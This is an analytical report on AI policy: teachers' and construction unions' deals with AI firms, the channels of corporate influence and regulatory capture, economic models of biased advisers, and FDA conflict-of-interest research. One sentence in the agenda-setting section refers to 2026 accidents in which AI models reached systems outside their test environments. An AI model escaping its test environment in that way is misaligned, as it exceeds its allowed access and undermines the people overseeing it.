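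Sparks also warns that AI could identify pupils from anonymous data. Microsoft may use technical data to improve its products once it has removed anything that identifies a pupil, though it may not train generative models on it. But researchers have shown that AI can often identify someone by combining pieces of anonymous information. In Sparks's example, AI could identify a child from one teacher's notes mentioning a type of dyslexia, a pupil's essay about a family fight on holiday in Maine, and another teacher's request for help writing to a child whose parents are divorcing after such a trip.

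The academy can end Microsoft's participation in the agreement if the company commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, but Microsoft is also the academy's largest funder. Districts have no such funding tie and can sue under their own contracts, so they are the more credible enforcers, provided they have lawyers and notice the breach.

Critics have mostly objected to the lack of a law. Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* (2026) reports that Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, praised the unions but condemned Congress for not acting first, and asked whether schools should be using AI products at all. That question is harder for the AFT than for Fairplay, because the AFT runs an academy that trains teachers to use AI. The academy helps the companies that sell AI even if they have no say in the curriculum, and the union would find it embarrassing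 to conclude that schools should buy less of it.

The union has responded to concerns about independence several times. In an October 2025 mailing, the AFT acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about technology companies in education but argued that AI was already in schools and that "no one is going to help us but us". It said teachers had helped design the curriculum. In May 2026, Weingarten told Education Week (2026) that the companies had kept their promise not to influence the training. She also complained they were slow to accept the academy's privacy standards because doing so would require changes to their products.

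The union's actions are better evidence than its statements. That same month Weingarten called for a ban on pupils using AI in elementary school and a ban on companion chatbots for under-16s. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the union's New York City affiliate, supports the city's one-year moratorium on most pupils' use of AI. Both positions would reduce the sponsors' sales in the largest school system in the country. The sponsors' funding is also small for a union of this size, at roughly $2.60 per member per year, but the academy depends on it heavily. Nobody can know what the AFT would have demanded if it had paid for the training itself. On the evidence so far, the partnership looks more like a bargain that gave each side something than a sign that the union has changed sides.

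The AFT (2026) announced on 9 November that Anthropic had also signed a binding agreement, which the union says will make safety and privacy standards enforceable in thousands of schools. Other unions have made looser deals. In December 2023 the AFL-CIO and Microsoft agreed to share information about AI, to bring workers' views into its development and to work together on public policy. Agreements like these give workers countervailing power without a minister having to grant it. They also mean that when officials next want an independent labour view on Microsoft, the obvious organisations to ask already have a relationship with the company.

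Parents and pupils did not sign the schools agreement, although it is mainly about pupils' data. Pupils and teachers may disagree on some questions, such as whether a tool should record how a teacher treats her class.

### Unions that build data centres

Workers have differing interests in AI policy, though governments often treat "labour" as one interest that one person can represent. Members of construction unions, for example, build the data centres that AI runs on. Virginia has more data centres than any other US state. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by its legislature's audit commission, reports that a typical large centre employs about 1,500 people at the busiest point of construction and about 50 once it is running.

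An electrician's job on a data centre site ends within a year or two, so her union wants the next project to start soon and has good reason to support data centres at planning hearings and oppose moratoriums. It will argue with companies about whether they hire union labour, but seldom about whether to build. Call-centre workers and nurses encounter AI in their own jobs, where it remains after construction ends. Construction work is also harder to automate than office work for now, so electricians and pipefitters have less to fear from AI products.

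The interests can conflict directly. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centre equipment cost the state more than $900 million in the 2023 financial year, according to the same commission. The exemption brings work to the building trades, but a teachers' union might see it as lost school funding. Both kinds of union belong to the AFL-CIO, whose leaders must find a position that neither would object to. This may be one reason union federations say more about training and consultation than about whether AI should expand.

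AI companies support the building trades as well as teachers. In 2025 Google announced funding for the electrical training alliance, which the electricians' union runs jointly with employers, to train 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 new apprentices. The electricians already favoured data centres before the funding, so it probably changed few minds. An official choosing a labour member for an AI panel should still ask which union the candidate comes from. An electricians' leader would bring expertise to a panel on electricity supply, and might vote with the companies on most questions there, but would have no special knowledge to offer a panel on automated hiring.

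### Workers without a union

Most American workers have no union to represent them in AI policymaking. In 2024, 9.9% of employees were union members, and only 5.9% in the private sector. Membership is lowest in some of the industries where chatbots are spreading fastest, at around 1% or 2% in finance and in professional and technical services. Teachers are the exception, since roughly two-thirds of those in public schools belong to a union or a similar association. A union official can therefore speak for teachers with much more authority than for insurance clerks or freelance translators.

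Union leaders answer that they are the only people large numbers of workers have elected, and that what they win often reaches non-members. For instance, the Spanish rule on algorithms covers workers in every company with elected representatives, whether or not they belong to a union. Many non-union workers also seem to want what unions offer. *Voice Gaps at Work* (Kochan et al., 2019) describes a 2017 survey in which nearly half of American non-union workers said they would vote for a union, and most workers said they had less say over their jobs than they ought to have.

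That shows a demand for representation but does not authorise any particular leader. A union has good reasons to put its members first, because they pay for it and can vote its officers out. American law also obliges it to represent fairly only the workers it bargains for. Evidence also supports Lowi's complaint that organisations represent some of their members better than others. For *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007), Dara Strolovitch surveyed 286 American groups that speak for women, racial minorities and people on low incomes, and found they worked harder on issues affecting their better-off members than on those affecting the most disadvantaged.

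Governments in the United States have few ready ways to hear from non-union workers. In 1935, to prevent fake unions, Congress barred employers from setting up and controlling staff committees that negotiate over working conditions. The rule has also left most American workplaces without anything like a German works council, which every employee can vote for. So when officials reserve a labour seat on an AI body, a union official nearly always fills it. This is far better than having no one from the workforce, but a non-union insurance clerk, whose job may change most, has no part in choosing that official.

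## How AI companies influence policy

An insurance clerk whose job may change because of AI has little influence on AI policy, partly because nobody has organised people like her. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and Stigler based his theory of regulation partly on Olson's work. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler concluded that a compact group of producers will find it easier to act together than consumers will.

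Suppose a proposed rule is worth $100 million to five AI firms, or $20 million each, and costs 100 million people $2 each. The public would lose $200 million, leaving the country $100 million worse off. But if one firm spent $5 million on lobbyists and won the rule, it would still be $15 million ahead, even if the other four paid nothing. Someone who spent an hour reading about the rule would probably value that hour at more than the $2 at stake. If everyone gave ten cents, opponents of the rule would have $10 million to fight it. But each person knows that her ten cents won't decide the outcome, and that she will save her $2 anyway if the others pay. If most people think this way, opponents won't raise the money.

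The calculation shows who has a reason to organise, but it doesn't predict who will win. A politician can win votes by drawing public attention to an obscure rule, foundations can pay advocacy groups to watch for such rules, and the five firms may want different things. Other compact groups also have a reason to organise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the economic interests of established groups in fields such as law, health care and education, which could also try to steer an AI regulator. A medical association that wants to keep chatbots out of diagnosis has much the same advantage over patients as an AI company has over the clerk.

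### An early map of the channels

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with experts, held in January and February 2024, about how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, a few of them European. None worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence, asked which mattered most at the time, and invited additions.

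| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence on the news media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 |

These numbers show which channels experts had noticed, not how much each one changed policy. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about the companies' influence. The majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies and rules that put duties on businesses that use a model but not on its developer. Only three talked about companies using rules against their competitors.

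The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to providing legal certainty. People who disagree about what regulation is for will often disagree about whether industry has captured it.

### Setting the agenda

Before officials debate a rule, companies try to influence what problem it is meant to solve, using workshops, briefings and their own voluntary standards. Busy officials receive a ready-made account of the problem, often with a solution that at least one company already follows. In 2023, for example, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to how capable its models become. One expert told Wei and colleagues that announcements like this effectively set the agenda for regulation. The researchers add that this influence isn't always harmful and that self-regulation can be useful.

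Companies can also benefit from what the policy agenda leaves out. One AI ethics researcher complained that the attention paid to generated text and images lets companies avoid questions about military and surveillance uses. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating military strategy with an army that produces all the statistics. Trade unions and consumer groups can have strong views on whether an algorithm should decide who gets a loan, but few can contribute to a debate about how to measure its error rate.

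This channel fails when publicly visible events raise a different problem. After the accidents of summer 2026, the White House wanted to discuss models that had reached systems outside their test environments, even if the companies would have preferred other topics.

### Supplying information

Officials often depend on a company for facts about its own models, such as what data went into them or what a safety test would cost. The company provides documents, demonstrations and engineers' time, but it can choose what to disclose. Experts told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that some companies said they had no information about working conditions at their data suppliers. Companies also tend to volunteer examples of responsible use, which make regulation look less necessary.

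Companies can influence an agency by giving it too much information as well as too little. Wendy Wagner, the legal scholar who described information capture in 2010, was mainly concerned with groups that overwhelm an agency with technical material. The agency must consider all of it, and few outsiders have the time or money to follow. The one expert who raised this tactic mentioned the many industry comments on a voluntary AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. This is weak evidence, since companies might send many comments simply because they have a lot to say.

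A company loses much of this influence when officials can check what it tells them. They might test the model themselves, ask a rival or require the company to publish its data. Wei and colleagues recommend fully funding NIST, partly so that the government relies less on industry expertise.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbyists offer officials arguments, early warning of objections and suggested wording. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and the total number of AI lobbyists there had more than doubled in a year. Industry also accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission recorded that year. One expert said that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because refusing would look like a snub.

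Companies also lobby through trade associations, which may make one firm's position look like the view of the whole industry. Two experts said that larger companies may have more control over these associations' decisions. A company can support regulation in public while its association opposes it, and Wei and colleagues note that many firms are much less supportive of it in private. Lobbying works less well when rival firms give officials conflicting advice, or when voters care enough about an issue to make private favours risky.

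Only four experts named donations and gifts in early 2024, but more would probably have done so during the 2026 midterm elections. Much of the new money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz that aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. Anthropic, which wants Congress to regulate AI, gave $40 million to a rival group, Public First Action, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) in the New York Post.

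The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI bill and was running for Congress. According to an Intercept analysis of campaign records, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. He lost in June. Other legislators may well have taken that as a warning, which is part of the purpose of such spending. But groups on both sides spent heavily, so the result does not show that the spending against him caused his defeat. Bores said that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

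Super PAC spending was less successful in the November general election. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent $250 million. It finds that the candidates they backed won all the safe races, but that most of their money in competitive races went to losers. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Supporting a certain winner can still make sense, since she may take the donor's calls for years. Campaign money seems to fail mainly when voters know who the donor is and dislike that donor. Before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were already changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties.

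### Funding research

Companies give universities and think tanks grants, professorships and access to computing power that few academics could afford. Officials then receive research from people whom the industry funds but does not employ. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that firms can support people whose sincere views already match their own, giving those people more time to write and more invitations to speak. If ten honest scholars disagree about a rule and a company funds the three who oppose it, officials may hear mostly from those three, even if the company never asks anyone to change a conclusion.

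Relying on companies for computing power has a similar effect, because researchers who borrow a company's machines tend to study questions that interest the company. Even critics of the industry often have ties to it. At one conference, the ethics researcher asked a small group, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind laboratory, and a large share had.

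Funding research fails to give AI companies influence over policy when independently funded researchers check the results, or when company-funded researchers publish criticism, as academics with secure jobs can. Disclosure of funding helps officials know when to look for a second opinion, but it doesn't reveal which studies were never done because nobody funded them.

### Movement of staff

Companies want to hire officials who have worked on AI rules because they know how the government interprets those rules and whom to call. The best-known European case is Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the AI company Mistral as an adviser and shareholder. He then lobbied for looser rules for companies like Mistral in the EU's AI Act. In the United States, an aide to Senator Schumer went to work for Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at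 Schumer's first AI forum.

An official who leaves for an AI company gets a better salary, and one who is still in government may avoid annoying a future employer. But an engineer who leaves a company for a regulator may be the only person there who can tell when the company is exaggerating. Companies have also paid for technical advisers in congressional offices. A former staffer said that such expertise can make the most extreme regulation less likely. That could be because the companies got their way or because the advice led to a better law.

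Hiring a former minister doesn't guarantee the result a company wants. The final AI Act still placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, though some of those duties were lighter for open-source models. The experts disagreed about how much staff movement mattered in 2024, and some expected more of it once there were rules to interpret.

### Shared social standing

This kind of influence does not require payment. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter in the book Carpenter and Moss edited, Kwak (2014) asks why American bank regulators favoured the banks so consistently before 2008. He thinks material self-interest and honest argument cannot fully explain it, and suggests that cultural capture, in which regulators tacitly share an industry's assumptions, also played a part. He says this can happen because regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people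 they see as members of their own group, people they regard as having higher status, and people they know socially.

All three can apply to the same visitor. Kwak imagines an official meeting a bank's lawyer who went to the same law school, earns several times as much and sends her children to the same school as his. The official may find her argument more convincing for these reasons, even though they don't make it any better.

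Psychologists have produced such effects in the laboratory. In one experiment that Kwak cites, researchers chose some players more or less at random and called them "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz. The other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank. An executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the man, who worked for the bank's existing regulator.

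In seven of the interviews in Wei and colleagues' study of AI policy, experts cited status as a source of industry influence. One said that politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another said that executives present engineers as the only people who understand the risks and dismiss other experts as out of date. But none of the experts thought that officials saw themselves as part of the AI industry, unlike the bank regulator, who apparently saw himself as part of the bank.

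Cultural capture should be weaker where officials have a strong identity. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often join because they want to protect the environment. He accepts that it is usually impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy, because there are always other explanations for what someone believes. For example, an official who turns against a licensing scheme after dinner with three chief executives may have been swayed by flattery or by a good argument.

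### What news reports add

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, avoidance of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. Seven researchers developed the list over ten months of weekly meetings, where they discussed news stories and earlier studies of tobacco, oil and drug companies.

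The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. It drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared with each other. The other 75 were Reuters reports on AI regulation from around the time of the first three global AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same labels for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. One of them, for example, labelled a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of a government. The two then settled their differences and dropped that label.

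The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles had none. Influence on public debate and avoidance of the law were the most common categories. Articles described companies disregarding existing laws in 17% of cases and misinterpreting them in 14%. About half of the articles contained an argument that the researchers regarded as a justification for capture. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it is red tape (15%), followed by appeals to the national interest.

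These findings are useful as a catalogue, but Birhane and colleagues use "capture" more loosely than Carpenter and Moss do. Breaking copyright law does not in itself change any regulation. And some rules do stifle innovation, so finding that argument in an article does not show that anyone is misleading the public.

The counts also depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles researchers had shared but in only 3% of those from Reuters, although interviewees had named advocacy as important in 13 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews. Private meetings rarely make the news, but lawsuits and fines do, which may be why law-breaking ranks so high. Press coverage may also be biased. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis in which 67% of the New York Times' quotations on AI came from technology companies and 6% from civil society.

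Experts' impressions and news stories can therefore show which methods companies use, but not how a rule would have read without them. Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not reveal any effect on regulation. To measure such an effect, researchers have to compare what companies asked for with what changed in the rules.

### Weak rules, and strict rules that burden rivals

Companies can use most of these channels to ask for weaker rules or for rules that keep competitors out, which Stigler emphasised. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, gives the standard example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

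Strict rules can protect large firms even when nobody intends it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's point that established drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe far more easily than small innovators can. Much of the cost is fixed. A $5 million safety audit would take 0.05% of a company's yearly revenue if that revenue were $10 billion, but 25% if it were $20 million. The audit may still be worth having, as drug trials are, but it will reduce competition.

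Critics say leading AI developers are now asking for rules of this kind. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and OpenAI called for international technical standards under American leadership. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that critics see both moves as partly meant to protect the two companies from smaller rivals. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that "capture" is the wrong word only because big business created the rules in the first place. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulating AI but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

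Some critics have money at stake. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, has warned that the safety rules these companies want could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. His warning is more credible because he is an investor in Anthropic and would presumably profit from an oligopoly that included it. Other critics would gain from weaker rules. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies that complain of capture are sincere, since the complaint is a good argument against regulating them.

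Defenders of AI developers can argue that the companies mean what they say when they ask for regulation. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes two Axios journalists who think the companies "don't trust themselves, or each other" to control AI in an unregulated race, though Political Wire adds that they may just want to block competitors. A company that fears an accident has an honest reason to want a rule that binds everyone, because it also fears losing customers if it slows down alone.

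Defenders may also point out that rules can exempt small firms. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Competitors that can afford to train such models can also afford an audit, and one economist told Wei and colleagues that the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars.

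That last argument is convincing for companies that build the largest models from scratch, but less so for those that adapt or release a free model. If a law required developers to be able to switch off every copy of a dangerous model, a company that runs its models on its own computers could comply fairly easily, but one that lets people download its models could not, whatever its size. Another expert said in 2024 that developers were not yet trying to use regulation to protect their market position, because they had not turned their products into successful businesses, but they have since done so.

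A rule can both make the public safer and enrich the companies that support it, so their motives alone cannot settle the dispute. The details of the proposal are more informative. A rule is less suspicious if it exempts small firms and requires its supporters to do something new and expensive, and more suspicious if it turns their current practices into law. The former congressional staffer thought large companies might want the second kind of rule because it would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

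By this standard, the proposals to relax competition law deserve the closest look. Antitrust law normally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, so companies that want to slow down together may need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. A joint slowdown could prevent a dangerous race, but it could also let leading companies delay costly new models and keep prices high. A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff covers only the sharing of information about threats. Under it, a company could warn a rival about a security flaw, but the two could not agree on when to release their next models.

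## Whether the mix of advisers changes the quality of advice

An AI company that asks for a rule may profit from it and still be right about it. Officials have this problem with nearly every adviser, because people who know a subject well usually have a stake in it. Economists have worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from such people, and when it helps to consult a second adviser with different interests. There is less evidence from real advisory bodies, and the best of it comes from drug and chemical regulation.

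### What officials can learn from one biased adviser

Suppose an education ministry wants to know in what share of lessons pupils should use chatbots. The best share could be anything from 0 to 1, and the ministry considers every value equally likely. A chatbot company has run trials and knows the best share. It earns more when pupils use chatbots more, so it wants the ministry to choose a share that is higher than the best one by a fixed amount, b. The ministry knows this and wants to get as close to the best share as it can, but it cannot check what the company tells it.

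If b is 0.05 and the ministry simply believed the company, the company would report 0.65 when the truth was 0.60. If the ministry subtracted 0.05 from every report, the company would report 0.70, and so on without end, so no exact figure is credible. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that vaguer messages can be. In their model the adviser reports, in effect, only which of several intervals contains the truth, and the decision-maker can believe the report because the adviser would not gain by lying. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such outcomes exist, and repaired it.)

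With b at 0.05, the company can credibly send three messages: "low" for anything below about 0.13, "medium" from there to 0.47, and "high" above that. The ministry then chooses the middle of the reported interval, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. Suppose the truth is 0.45 and the company wants 0.50. An honest report of "medium" gets it 0.30, which is 0.20 too low, while "high" gets it 0.73, which is 0.23 too high. The company therefore tells the truth, because the only exaggeration available would leave it further from what it wants.

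At the border between two intervals, the company must be equally happy with either message, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. N intervals of these lengths fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N−1)b < 1. When b is 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the company can use at most three. With N intervals, the ministry's average squared error is 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3. The first term is the error from N equal intervals, and the second is the extra error because the intervals are unequal.

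| Company's bias, b | Credible messages | Intervals | Ministry's choices | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0–0.1, 0.1–1 | 0.05, 0.55 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, the same as no advice | 0–1 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

Even a small bias can make advice much less accurate. The ministry's typical error is about 0.13 (the square root of 0.016), more than twice the company's bias. The ministry's choices are still right on average, so the company has not fooled it, but the ministry gets less detailed information. The company loses from this too, because it would rather be believed. A regulator that no industry has captured can therefore get poor advice from a company even when it fully understands the company's motives.

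The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that a decision-maker may do better by letting the adviser decide. If the ministry let the company choose, the result would always be 0.05 too high, for a squared error of only 0.0025. Even with b at 0.2, the error would be 0.04 rather than 0.061. This is a reasonable argument for letting AI companies write some of their own standards, as the signatories of the White House accord are doing. However, it holds only if the companies want nearly what the public wants, and even then all the errors would favour the companies.

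### Adding a second adviser

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, added a second adviser who also knows the truth and speaks after hearing the first. If both advisers are biased in the same direction, the ministry learns no more than it would from the less biased one alone. A second chatbot company has little reason to correct an exaggeration that suits it, so the ministry learns nothing from its agreement.

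A second adviser with the opposite bias helps, unless the biases are very large. Suppose this adviser is a teachers' union that knows the trial results but wants a lower share than they justify. The company knows that the union will object to any large exaggeration. The ministry can also put more trust in anything the two agree on. Krishna and Morgan showed that if the advisers get a further chance to rebut each other, the ministry may even learn the exact truth.

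The result for advisers with the same bias depends on their speaking in turn. If the ministry asked two companies separately and promised to use the lower figure, neither could gain by exaggerating alone. But the companies could defeat the rule by agreeing on a figure beforehand, which is easy for firms in the same trade association. The ministry would also end up using a figure that one company had mistakenly set too low. Still, a panel's secretary could reasonably ask each company for written answers before the first meeting.

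The direction of panel members' biases therefore matters more than the number of members. Seven company members who all want light rules may tell officials little more than one would, while an eighth who wants strict rules could tell them a lot. The direction of members' biases can change with the issue, so the President's science council could give good advice on chip prices, where its members' companies want different things, and poor advice on issues that divide employers from employees.

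These results do not require equal numbers on each side, because the models deal with information, not voting. One well-informed union official among 12 company members could expose an exaggeration, but the 12 could then outvote her. The models also do not show that biased advisers are better than neutral ones, since a single adviser with no bias (b = 0) can report the truth. Opposing biases are useful when everyone who knows the answer has a stake in it, as is often true of unreleased AI models.

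### Where the models may not fit

Both advisers in Krishna and Morgan's model know the truth exactly, but in AI policy often neither does. Developers are regularly surprised by what their models do, and a union may have no usage data at all. An opponent who knows nothing can only contradict everything, which does not help the ministry. Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) studies advisers who must pay to learn the truth, and gives lobbyists studying regulation as an example. A large company can afford such research much more easily than a parents' group.

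The ministry must also know which way each adviser leans. Officials who assume that AI companies always want light rules will take a company's support for a strict rule as strong evidence that the rule is needed. If the company supports it because smaller rivals could not afford to comply, the officials have misread its bias.

Crawford and Sobel assumed that talk is free and that nobody can check it, which economists call cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin suspect that people share most information this way. But Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes another group of models, in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. Listeners in these models can infer that a silent adviser has something to hide. The company with the best safety results publishes them, the second-best publishes so that nobody will take it for the worst, and soon only the worst has a reason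 to stay quiet. So officials may need an opposing adviser less if they can check a claim.

Several other assumptions may not hold, and the advice could be better or worse than this analysis suggests. A company that advises a ministry every year may exaggerate less because it wants to be believed next time. But if panel members can trade favours, their agreement is no longer good evidence that the policy is right. The analysis also assumes that the ministry wants the right answer.

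### Whether diverse groups solve problems better

Another argument for mixed panels, separate from bias, is about problem solving. Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) argued in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* that people who think differently get stuck at different points in a problem, so a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals.

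They tested this with a simulation of 2,000 positions in a circle, each with a random score between 0 and 100. Each solver had its own search rule, such as checking 3, 7 and 11 places ahead, and moved whenever it found a higher score. When it could no longer find one, the next solver continued from the same position. In one version, groups of the ten best individual solvers averaged about 92.6, while groups of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged about 94.5. The best solvers tended to have similar rules, so they got stuck at the same positions.

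Hong and Page also proved that if the pool of solvers is large enough, a big enough random group will almost certainly beat an equally big group of the best individuals. The theorem assumes that no single solver always finds the best solution, but that for any solution short of the best, at least one solver can improve on it.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that the theorem is close to trivial. In a very large pool, the "best individuals" are all copies of one solver, so the group can do no better than that solver alone. The theorem also assumes that for every wrong answer, someone can improve on it, and the random group is large enough to include those people. Thompson also found that the theorem as first stated was false because it overlooked ties between equally good solutions. She argued that the random groups in the simulation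 did well because of their randomness, not their diversity.

An extra assumption that rules out ties repairs the theorem. The philosopher Daniel Singer (2019) defended the simulation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, arguing that the variety of the solvers' rules does explain the result. Defenders can also answer that a simple theorem is useful if it shows what a varied group needs to succeed. But Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that the advantage of varied groups depends on the problem. A solver that does well on one problem has no special skill at the next if scores are completely random, but skill carries over on more orderly problems, where groups of the best performers can win.

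Thompson seems right that the theorem gives almost no independent support for diverse panels, because its conclusion is so close to its assumptions. The simulation is better evidence, but it shows only that variety can help. Neither applies to a panel whose members want different things. Hong and Page's solvers all agree on which of two solutions is better once they see both, whereas a nurse and a hospital's finance director may disagree about the best staffing algorithm even after seeing every result. The argument fits technical tasks with a shared goal, such as finding the ways a sepsis alert can fail. It gives no reason to add members who differ in age or employer but would look for the same failures.

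### How financial ties relate to votes on drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a good source of data on biased advisers because members of its drug committees vote individually and on the record, and some have ties to drug companies. A committee hears from the drug's maker, questions the company and FDA staff, and then votes. The FDA need not follow the vote, but *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) cites federal data showing that the agency fully follows its committees' recommendations 84% of the time.

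In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter compared how members with different kinds of financial tie voted, using 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) converts her results into probabilities. Overall, members had a 52% chance of voting in the sponsor's favour. The chance was 63% for members with financial interests only in the sponsor, and 84% for those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

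According to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), two earlier studies had found no significant link between financial conflicts and votes, but Pham-Kanter's much larger data set let her detect one. The pattern fits the theory well, since ties to rival companies should have opposing effects on a member's vote. But she measured whether members voted for the sponsor, which is the right vote if the drug works. The results also cannot show that money changed anyone's mind, since a company may invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already think highly of its drug.

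Her finding about members with several ties probably does not apply to most AI rules. Approving one company's drug often hurts its rivals, so an adviser's ties to the company and to its rivals can offset each other. A law that made AI developers liable for accidents would cost all of them money, so a professor with grants from three developers might be at least as reluctant to recommend it as a professor with a grant from one. The finding is more likely to apply when officials must choose between companies, such as when a school system buys a chatbot.

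Later findings are less clear. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Definitions vary considerably in this field. In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies, the reported share of meetings with a conflicted voting member ranges from 15% to over 70%.

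Cooper and Golec also studied what happened after Congress passed a law that effectively kept members with conflicts of interest off the committees. Members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose, the opposite of what one would expect if the excluded members had been favouring sponsors. The law may not have caused the whole increase, because the drugs under review may also have changed. The loss of expertise is still a warning for AI bodies such as the EU's scientific panel, which bars anyone working for an AI provider. A few companies hold much of the knowledge about the largest models, so a strict rule could exclude an even larger share of the people who understand them.

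Votes alone cannot show whether a committee was right, so Golec and Cooper's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2015) compared them with outside benchmarks, including the sponsor's share price. According to Gaffney's *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (2015), Golec and Cooper saw little practical effect from conflicts of interest. But a share price reflects what investors expect a drug to earn, which is a poor guide to whether patients should take it.

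Canen and Iaryczower come closest to measuring accuracy. They took transcripts of FDA committee meetings from 2007 to 2020 and used machine learning to turn the presenters' answers into signals for or against approval. They then fitted a mathematical model of how members learn from those signals and when they stop asking questions, and used it to estimate how often each committee would approve a drug that is safe and effective and reject one that is not.

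Canen and Iaryczower put the chance of a correct recommendation above 80% for seven of the 15 committees and below 50% for four. Those four did poorly because their members leaned too far towards approval or rejection, not because they lacked information. This made them excellent at avoiding one kind of mistake but bad at avoiding the other. In simulations, shorter discussions generally made recommendations much less accurate, while replacing the members with government scientists or with researchers from leading institutions improved some committees and made others worse.

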